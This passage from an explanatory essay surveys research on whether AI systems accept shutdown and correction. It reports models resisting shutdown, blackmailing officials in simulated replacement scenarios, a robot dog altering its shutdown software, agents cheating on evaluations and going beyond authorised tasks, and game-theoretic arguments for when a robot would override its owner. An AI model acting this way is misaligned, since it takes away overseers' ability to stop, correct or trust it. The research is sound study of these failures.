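Jose and Stastny tried a more ambitious remedy, which failed. They wanted to protect a model in advance against training that its developers might not control. Before the coding tasks, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models not trained on the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 in separate runs against 0.25 to 0.36. Developers who relied on the model's stated views would have wrongly expected it to become less misaligned than the others.

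Inoculation prompting has a mixed record. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated nearly every time with such a prompt and almost never once the researchers removed it. Jose and Stastny mention another replication that found no measurable benefit. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained with the prompt can later misbehave when it receives instructions of a similar form, even ones with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the method. They studied training by example rather than by reward, so their results don't show how often this happens in Anthropic's own models.

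### Can people predict the side effects?

Harmful training data can be hard for even a careful developer to notice before using them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for datasets that read like ordinary training material but cause a behaviour they do not seem to be about. The search produced 6,575 such datasets, covering eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown.

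The researchers then asked machine-learning researchers to predict the effects of training on 64 datasets, which ranged from obvious to surprising. Their predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 per cent of the time, so software may be able to screen data better than people can.

These numbers don't measure how often ordinary data have side effects, because the search favoured datasets whose effects were hard to predict. It also tuned them on a very small model, though many worked on larger ones too. But Ye and colleagues cite a real accident of this kind. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset of business skills, and it turned out after release that the data had made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used what it learned to improve the training of the next version.

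### A theorem about trained agents and shutdown

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, applied the swapping argument to whether a robot will accept being switched off if training leaves its goal partly undetermined. They call the set of reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training its *training-compatible goal set*. In CoinRun, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

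They then consider an agent in a new situation, where it can shut down or carry on but can't return to anything it met in training. For example, a robot trained only in kitchens arrives at a warehouse. It can shut down at the door, or it can go in and stay for good at the shelves, the loading bay or the charger. It gets the reward for shutting down only once, but it gets a place's reward at every step it stays there. If each reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, staying in a place for good is worth 10 times the reward for a single step there.

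Suppose the robot's goal gives 0.90 to being off, 0.07 to the shelves, 0.06 to the loading bay and 0.05 to the charger. The best it can do inside is 10 × 0.07 = 0.70, so it shuts down. Swapping the value of being off with the value of any one of the three places makes that place worth 10 × 0.90 = 9, so a robot with the new goal goes in. The swap changes nothing about kitchens, so the new goal fits the robot's training just as well as the old one.

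So for each goal that favours shutdown, three others favour carrying on. Among goals that differ only in how they distribute the same warehouse rewards, at least three-quarters lead the robot to avoid shutdown. With *n* places of this kind, the share is at least *n*/(*n* + 1), which is over 99 per cent for 100 places.

These shares are probabilities only if training is equally likely to produce each goal in the set, an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifications. They also assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that it gives enough weight to later rewards, and that no reward is negative. The last assumption fails for the dinner robot, which loses a point for every minute that dinner is late. Once it can no longer finish dinner, it may lose fewer points by switching off than by staying on.

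Thorstad uses his example of the unattended snake to reject the assumption of equal likelihood, arguing that trained systems carry ideas over to similar cases. He thinks a model would be more likely to honour an urgent shutdown request that came with good reasons than an unexplained announcement in the middle of a task. He also notes that Krakovna and Kramar do not argue that situations like the warehouse are common or would lead to catastrophe. Tarsney's broader reservation about such theorems is that results with strong assumptions about goals or environments lend only limited support to instrumental convergence.

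The CoinRun results support Thorstad's main point. If every compatible goal were equally likely, agents from different training runs should have learned many different goals, but Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour each time. Their agent was also generalising from similar cases, since every earlier level had rewarded it for going right. The model trained on insecure code seems to have done something comparable by treating bad code as similar to bad medical advice. Thorstad is right that trained systems respond to similarities, but these may not be the similarities their designers had in mind.

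His objection therefore rules out using *n*/(*n* + 1) as a forecast, but the swapping argument still holds. It proves that good behaviour in training isn't enough to establish what a robot will do in a really new situation. What the robot does there depends on how it generalises, which designers have to find out by testing.

### Finding faults and repairing them

Faults in training would matter less if developers could reliably remove them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents the job of fixing ten known failures, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and *sycophancy* (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the research literature, proposing training methods, trying each one on a small model for about half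 an hour, and sharing their results.

The researchers scored each method by the fraction of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. The agents worked on three to five tests of the same failure at once, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, so the agents could not succeed by fixing only one symptom.

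For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers tried on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, also worked. The agents beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which those researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven, because the people had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

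The study concerns faults that people have already described and can measure in several ways. When the agents had only one test to work with, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. None of the ten failures is resistance to shutdown. A model like those in the experiments with insecure code might also pass every test that didn't mention code. The study is therefore strong evidence that developers can repair the faults they know about, but much weaker evidence that they can repair faults they don't know about.

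The repair process was itself prone to the faults it was meant to repair. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs, found cheating in 2.4 per cent of them and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. Others built training data to imitate the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules.

### Was GPT-6.1 Astra a success or a failure of design?

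On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, did not publicly identify.

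The model had improved in other ways, handling complex tasks better and being less likely to stop before finishing, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, which fits the earlier worry about selecting agents for persistence. But OpenAI has not yet established the cause. Training may have rewarded finished work too heavily, which would be a specification error, or it may have rewarded the right balance between finishing work and staying within scope but still produced a model that lacked it.

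Whether the design failed depends on whether "design" includes testing, as Pinker thinks it should. The training alone failed. OpenAI had strong reasons to want a model that stayed within its instructions, especially after the attack on Hugging Face, but the new model was worse at this than the last. With testing included, the design worked, because OpenAI looked for the fault, found it and gave up a planned launch. This was a success for careful engineering, but it doesn't show that good design makes it unnecessary to stop a machine, because it depended on people being able and willing to stop the launch.

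Deciding not to release a model protects its future users, but it can't protect anyone from what the model does before that decision. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test. OpenAI says it has since introduced an alignment evaluation that can block even internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, shows that a model can pass a company's checks and still have related faults. The UK's AI Security Institute tested it in simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, it reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and took it anyway.

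The institute cautioned that the model's behaviour may have changed because it recognised the simulation. Transformer, an AI news site, describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated. Such awareness could distort a test in either direction, since a model might attack a target it has worked out is fake, or behave well because it realises somebody is checking. OpenAI was able to catch GPT-6.1 Astra because it misbehaved during the tests.

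## Do current AI systems stop when told to?

OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because people controlled its release. Stopping an agent in the middle of a job is harder because the agent may be able to ignore or interfere with the request. Since 2025, researchers have tested this by giving AI models a job and telling them to stop before they finish.

*Shutdown resistance* is any behaviour that delays, ignores or prevents an authorised shutdown, whatever its cause. Several models have shown it in tests, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is a goal of surviving, a drive to finish the job, unclear instructions, or doubt about who is asking. Each cause would point to a different design error, although doubt about who is asking might not be an error.

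### An unfinished maths quiz

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. As Thorstad describes the experiment, each model had to solve a list of maths problems and run a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a message saying that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later questions.

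Without any instruction about how to treat the warning, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. According to ScienceAlert, eight of the thirteen models interfered with the shutdown at least once in 1,000 trials, and an instruction to allow it reduced the number to six. These counts include any model that interfered even once, so they don't show how often the models resisted. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 always allowed the shutdown unless instructed not to, but Grok 3's successor, Grok 4, was the most persistent in resisting.

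| Instruction to Grok 4 | Trials in which it resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| Allow shutdown (in the user's message) | 72% |
| Allow shutdown even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over any other instruction | 2% |
| Allow shutdown (in the system prompt) | 97% |

The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, which are supposed to carry more authority than a user's message. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the opposite of what a developer would reasonably expect.

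The same request worked much better on other models. Thorstad reports that a plain instruction in the user's message cut resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and 0 per cent in GPT-5.

### Did the models understand the instructions?

A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar quiz on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports the results for several versions of the instructions, with 1,000 trials of each.

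| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but you will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Shut down after you have submitted your answers | 100% |

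The 7 per cent looks worse than it is, because the team counted it as a failure if the system did anything except immediately ask for the next problem. Many failures were attempts to submit answers early or save work. Schlatter and colleagues counted only successful interference, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning included the need to complete the task or at least not lose its progress. In 89 per cent of these failures, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The clearer instructions may have worked partly because they told the model to keep asking for the next problem. Without this instruction, it had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

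The last two rows of the table count against a survival goal. A model with such a goal should resist most when it expects someone to wipe it, and should resist just as much after finishing its work, but Gemini did neither. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in 500 trials each of o3 and o4-mini, but 1,000 trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The team warned that resistance might return in a modified test. It also found that the clarified instructions from Palisade Research, where Schlatter and his co-authors work, were less effective than its own.

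A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that a model might still work out that shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal, and comply only because it gives more weight to an explicit instruction. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish an assigned task differs from a general tendency towards self-preservation that comes from training. He thought the first explained everything they had observed, though their results didn't rule out the second. The distinction matters to designers because rewriting the instructions can change an assigned task but might not overcome a tendency that comes from training.

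### Blackmail and a robot dog

The blackmail scene that Boudry explained as role-play comes from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, which tested 16 models (Fortune, 2025). The models worked towards harmless business goals at simulated companies that either planned to replace them or changed direction in a way that conflicted with those goals. Models from every developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets, often despite direct commands not to. VentureBeat puts the blackmail rates of leading models at 65 to 96 per cent. Anthropic built the scenarios to force a choice, so these rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people at work.

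In one variant, the models had no assigned goal and their replacement shared their priorities, but most still resorted to blackmail. This is the best evidence for a survival goal in any of these experiments, because the models had no task to protect. Anthropic suspected that faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up also contributed. However, *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model, which a wish for their own survival would not explain.

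Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a February 2026 test in which a language model controlled a physical robot dog and had to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the dog's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a large red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the dog down at its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes altered the shutdown software so that the dog would stay on.

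The robot dog resisted shutdown in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. With only ten physical trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the physical dog may be just as likely to resist as the simulated one. In a post on X, Palisade Research said that an explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2 of 100 simulated trials.

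The dog's button had an ordinary engineering fault, because it worked through software the model could change. If the button had cut the power directly, the dog would have stopped no matter what the model tried to do. The experiment exposed two design errors, one in the model's behaviour and one in the button meant to protect people from it.

### Interrupting ordinary work

Quizzes and blackmail plots are artificial, and models may recognise them as tests. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, devised a way to turn a record of ordinary work into a shutdown test:

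1. They record an agent doing a job, or take an existing recording.
2. They cut the recording off at some point before the end.
3. They insert a shutdown request there and ask the model they are testing to respond.

The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or check the request's digital signature, a code that shows whether the request came from the trusted operator. The signature addresses a weakness of earlier tests, in which a model could not tell a real order from a trick.

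The researchers used six requests: a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a halt because of an outage, a scheduled shutdown, a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its budget. They tested seven models in three settings: fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), completing command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2), and continuing recorded sessions between real developers and a coding agent (SWE-chat). With 50 tasks in each setting and ten interruption points for each request, there were 63,000 tests in total.

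The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Three models accounted for most of these failures. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7 per cent of tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 8.5 per cent and Kimi K3 in 3.9 per cent. Qwen also failed in 6.1 per cent of tests on SWE-chat. GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 failed in about 0.3 per cent of tests or fewer on all three benchmarks.

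"Non-compliance" here means that the model postponed the shutdown, refused it or tried to continue the task. It excludes empty or garbled replies, which didn't stop the task either. The models clearly chose to stop 96.8 per cent of the time on SWE-bench, 90.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 96.7 per cent on SWE-chat. These figures would matter more to someone using an off-switch than the non-compliance rate. On Terminal-Bench, almost one request in ten did not produce a clear stop.

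AI systems sometimes failed to comply even after a signature check had confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. On SWE-chat, this happened in roughly 0.8 per cent of all replies, or about 61 per cent of the non-compliant ones. Most of these replies postponed the shutdown rather than refusing it. Some were probably mistakes, because in 18.5 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies whose reasons the researchers classified, the system agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

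The researchers also asked two other language models to rate how much the transcripts looked like tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. SWE-chat scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for a separate set of conversations from real use. SWE-bench scored 0.95 and Terminal-Bench 0.98. The SWE-chat results are therefore less likely to reflect models behaving well because they thought they were being tested, although these ratings don't establish what the tested models themselves had recognised.

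### Stopping for the wrong person

Biyani and colleagues had earlier run a smaller version of the experiment without the signature check. They report much higher non-compliance on Terminal-Bench in those runs, at 47.5 per cent for Qwen and 23 per cent for Fable 5, which had never failed to comply when it could check the signature. But only the earlier runs counted replies that made no clear choice as non-compliance, so the share of replies that clearly chose to stop is a fairer comparison.

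The researchers also planted shutdown requests inside files and database results that the agents read while working. Nobody in charge had issued these requests, so the right response was to keep working. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Stopped, check available | Stopped, no check | Stopped for planted requests, no check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 96.3% | 12 of 32 |
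| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8% | 96.0% | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 71.5% | 93.3% | 5 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 15 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 93.9% | 77.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.1% | 70.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 73.9% | 52.5% | 0 of 32 |

Six of the seven models stopped more reliably when they could check the signature. The seventh, DeepSeek, stopped much less reliably, and a fifth of its replies with the check available made no clear choice. The check was meant to make the off-switch more trustworthy, but the extra procedure may have made the switch harder for DeepSeek to use.

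Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents with no way to check who is asking them to stop trade one failure, obeying planted requests, for another, ignoring genuine ones. Gemini almost always obeyed genuine requests but also stopped for most of the planted ones, while Qwen ignored every planted request and almost half of the genuine ones. If an agent obeys any message telling it to stop, anyone who can put text in front of it can stop it. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) describes how injected messages can also halt physical robots controlled by language models.

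The trade-off is weaker than it looks, however. All the planted requests used the wording of the overseer's emergency halt, but the figures for genuine requests average over all six wordings. With the overseer's wording alone and no signature check, Fable 5 stopped for 96 per cent of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench and for one planted request. DeepSeek and Kimi stopped for every genuine request with this wording and for five planted ones each. These samples are small, with about 50 genuine requests per model, but they suggest some models can often tell an order addressed to them from text in a file.

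### Which design error is to blame?

If models resist being stopped because they have a survival goal, training has produced a goal that nobody wrote, much as it taught the CoinRun agent to run to the right. Better instructions might not fix this, because the model would have the goal whatever its job was. The DeepMind results make a strong survival goal unlikely in the models DeepMind tested, though Anthropic's variant without an assigned goal leaves a weaker one possible.

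Schlatter and his colleagues at Palisade prefer the explanation that models resist shutdown because they are driven to finish the job. Palisade spokesperson Petr Lebedev told ScienceAlert that training teaches models to get around obstacles, and that a person who wants to shut a model down may be just another obstacle.

The ShutdownMod results give this explanation some support. When models could check signatures, the notice that the task had been cancelled produced the least non-compliance in all three settings. Cancellation removes the reason to keep running to finish the task, but it leaves any survival motive unchanged. The six requests also differed in other ways, however, so the lower non-compliance may have another cause. Depending on the setting, 12 to 26 per cent of the non-compliant replies gave as their reason that the task came first, and another 5 to 14 per cent that it was nearly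 finished. But about half of those on SWE-bench gave no reason, and a stated reason may not be the real one.

If this explanation is right, the fault lies in how developers weigh finishing a task against stopping when told to. The coffee robot that locked the kitchen door had the same fault. The low failure rates of GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 suggest that developers can largely correct it but don't always do so. In a separate test with one plain order to stop and no signature check, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to stop in 44 per cent of 50 trials, while its Opus 5 and Fable 5 stopped every time.

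If a system fails to stop because its instructions were unclear, the error lies with whoever wrote them, or with a designer who never decided which instruction should take priority. Google DeepMind describes this danger as accident risk, meaning harm that neither the user nor the model intended. This explanation supports the case for careful design, because a prompt is easy to rewrite.

Like a safeguard term, the easy fix works only if someone thinks of it in advance. Gemini failed to comply at once in 16 per cent of trials, even though the original instructions said that a shutdown message might appear and that it must comply. In ShutdownMod, one request told the agent that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and ordered it to cease all activity now. Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Developers may therefore need to test whether a model treats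 a message as an order, even when the order seems perfectly clear to them.

**Doubt about who is asking.** An agent that ignores an anonymous order to stop may be doing what its designers want. In that case, the error is in a system that gives it no way to check who sent the order. Doubt about the request was the most common stated reason on Terminal-Bench, where 38.6 per cent of non-compliant replies called the request suspicious. But most of those replies came from Qwen, which could have checked the signature and seldom did before dismissing a request, so providing a way to check may not be enough. Qwen failed to comply with 28.7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench requests it had not verified, compared with 1.8 per cent of those it had. The models chose whether to check, so this difference doesn't prove that checking made Qwen more obedient.

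These explanations can all be partly true, even of one model. Kimi once postponed a scheduled shutdown because it had not submitted its finished work. Kimi had already verified that the shutdown was genuine, so doubt can't have been the reason. Fixing only the signature check, or only the wording, would not prevent such failures.

### From unfinished work to catastrophe

Thorstad considers whether such experiments support the fear that people could not stop a machine that was about to destroy humanity. He sets out the argument like this:

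1. Some leading AI systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. So without substantial intervention, some leading future systems will probably do so too.
3. So some of them will probably resist shutdown even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad doesn't expect opponents to dispute the first two claims, but he thinks the evidence doesn't come close to supporting the third. He mainly criticises the maths quiz, in which nobody was harmed and the models had no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt their task. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from one study of one task. When the models were told to allow shutdown, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky, and he suggests that the results for the other twelve models might even be evidence against widespread resistance.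 He also points out that clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the DeepMind tests.

His complaint about relying on a single study is now weaker. ShutdownMod found non-compliance in newer models, across 150 tasks and recorded sessions, and some of it came after a model had confirmed that the request was genuine. But the new results also support his view that the problem varies greatly between models and that developers can reduce it. When Grok 4.6 could check the signature, it failed to comply in at most 0.4 per cent of tests in any setting. That test is very different from the quiz, but the result doesn't suggest that Grok 4's non-compliance was inevitable.

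His point about harm remains strong. Anthropic's scenarios involved serious harm, but they were simulations designed to leave the models few options, and role-play may explain some of the models' behavior. The experiments therefore provide much better evidence about everyday failures than about catastrophes.

ShutdownMod could also miss the most serious kind of resistance, because it tests what an agent does after a request to stop arrives and gives the agent no chance to prevent that request. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so a model that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more than these results suggest.

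## Is an off-switch worth having on a well-designed robot?

Experiments can measure how often current systems stop when told to, but they can't show whether a better-designed robot would need an off-switch. Theorists have approached that question by working out when a robot that tries to do what people want would not disable its off-switch.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple game between a person and a robot. Russell was one of the team. The robot has an action in mind and moves first. It can:

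- act at once, for example by disabling its off-switch and going ahead
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off

The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure how much she would value the action. She can judge the action when she sees it, though she could not have written down all her preferences in advance. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls games of this kind assistance games. They formalize Russell's remedy, a robot that learns what people value from what they do.

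Suppose the dinner robot is deciding whether to clear out the fridge. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the family will be pleased, worth 10, and a 40 per cent chance that it will throw out somebody's medicine, worth −20. Switching itself off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot waits for a person who always chooses correctly, she allows the good clear-out and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

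The robot gains from the switch because the person's decision whether to use it is evidence about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The proof doesn't cover random shutdowns, such as one caused by lightning, because they carry no information about the action.

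But people make mistakes. Suppose the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, the same for good and bad actions. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 20 × *e*, or 6 − 14*e*. The table compares this robot with two more confident ones.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Robot prefers to wait if the person errs |
|---|---|---|---|
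| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | less than about 43% of the time |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | less than about 9.5% of the time |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never (and even then it only ties) |

If the person is wrong more than 43 per cent of the time, the least confident robot switches itself off. The robot that is 95 per cent confident overrides anyone who is wrong more than about 9.5 per cent of the time, and the robot that is certain overrides anyone who is ever wrong.

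The calculation in the last row is the same whether or not the robot is right. A robot that is certain the fridge contains only rubbish will throw out the medicine while its owner reaches for the switch, because it attributes her objection to human error. A robot that is wrongly certain of its objective therefore has no incentive to respect the switch, even though this is when its owner most needs it.

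The owner can do the same calculation about the robot. If she always uses the switch correctly, it is worth having unless she is certain that the design is right. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the design is wrong, the switch raises the value of the clear-out from 8.5 to 9.5.

Getting the objective exactly right would not remove this doubt. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot might know precisely what a person wants but lack a fact she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The dinner robot could care about the family's health as much as they do and still not know that the unlabelled jar contains medicine.

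### How uncertain should the robot be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that designers should not make robots as unsure as possible, though the table might suggest it. A robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies has a stronger incentive to keep its off-switch but produces less value for its owner, and the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. For example, a dinner robot that can't tell a good recipe from a bad one will propose bad dinners, even if it readily lets its owner reject them.

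The kind of mistakes people make also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mainly when little is at stake. With one illustrative setting of their formula, she wrongly stops the good clear-out 12 per cent of the time but wrongly allows the bad one only 2 per cent of the time. A robot that is 60 per cent sure the clear-out is good still waits for her decision. A robot that is 95 per cent sure goes ahead, because waiting is now worth only 8.35, less than acting. Almost all of its expected loss from waiting comes from mistaken stops, so a robot can have reason to bypass even a person who is very good at preventing disasters.

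*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) concludes that designers should avoid machine-learning models that don't account for their own uncertainty, because these might disable the switch.

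*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can be right not to ask, even when the person is perfectly rational, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. The results above all treat the robot's decision to wait as a good sign. In the paper's example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. Running version 2.0 code on version 1.0 would crash the computer, for a payoff of −5.

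The other values here are illustrative. Suppose matching code is worth 3 and old code on the new system is worth -1. If the assistant always asks, the person will refuse on version 1.0, where a crash is too likely, and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 0.5. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 1.25, partly because she can infer from the question which kind of code it has. So an assistant with the right goal may sometimes bypass the person it serves, and she would find it hard to tell this assistant from one that bypassed her because its goal was wrong.

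### What if the robot doubts what people tell it?

The philosopher Sven Neth has two objections to the idea that uncertainty will make robots defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates one with an example adapted from Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking outright is therefore worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer always reflects what she wants.

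Alice's answer might be misleading because she mumbles, lies or deceives herself about what she wants. If the probability of this is ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. If Rob were more confident about the hotel, that threshold would be lower.

Rob might also listen to Alice and then ignore her. At an error rate of 2 per cent, he would book the hotel whatever she said, because he would consider a refusal a probable mistake. Neth concludes that an assistant can value information about people's wishes without letting them decide. Designers could try to build an assistant that assumes people never send misleading signals, but it would have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at many real tasks.

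His other objection is that a robot might not value the information. The off-switch game is closely related to a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that free information can't make an ideal decision-maker foreseeably worse off. The theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. It can fail for an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as designers might want a cautious robot to do, because such an agent may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. It can also fail for an agent that suspects its own reasoning may go wrong, as any physical machine's might.

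Neth accepts that a robot *should* override a person who is probably mistaken, if the robot's initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and they now have to specify the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard. He imagines a robot whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the robot starts out sure enough that people won't mind, it will go ahead without asking.

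This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a guarantee. It is less serious for the weaker claim that uncertainty makes robots easier to stop, which Neth doesn't dispute. He argues that nobody has shown refusals would be rare, and that a single refusal could be irreversible.

### More than obeying a button

A robot could obey its off-switch and still make itself hard to correct. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues therefore set a broader standard, *corrigibility*. As Thorstad sets out their definition, a corrigible agent:

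- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them
- tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break
- preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes

A dinner robot that stops whenever anyone presses its button could still fail this standard by persuading the family that they never need to press it, or by noticing that the button had come loose and saying nothing.

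Soares and colleagues tried to adjust an agent's objective so that the agent would accept being switched off but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares's group could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. The uncertain robot in the off-switch game does better because it has a reason to keep the switch working.

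### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, set a narrower goal than corrigibility. Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The difficulty arises only with agents that can interfere with the button, which Boudry's chess program can't do.

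Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will press a robot's button if the robot leaves it alone. The robot can reduce this to 2 per cent by hiding the button, or raise it to 90 per cent by making a nuisance of itself. Thornley's First Theorem is that a robot that prefers to stay on will reliably hide the button, and one that prefers to be off will reliably make a nuisance of itself. It holds for any agent that meets six conditions:

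- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- It plans at least one step ahead, by predicting what it would do next.
- It cares about what happens but not about whether it tampered with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind a shift in probability from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
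- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a higher chance of A and a lower chance of B.

The coffee robot avoided shutdown because it maximised a score. Thornley's theorem also applies to agents without a numerical score, since none of the listed conditions requires one.

The Second Theorem shows why it is difficult to design a useful robot that doesn't care whether it stays on. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 3, it must prefer a long run with 4 to that short run, because it prefers the long run with 4 to the long run with 3. It can therefore be indifferent between each short run and at most one long run, which makes at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference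 that could give it a reason to interfere with the off-switch.

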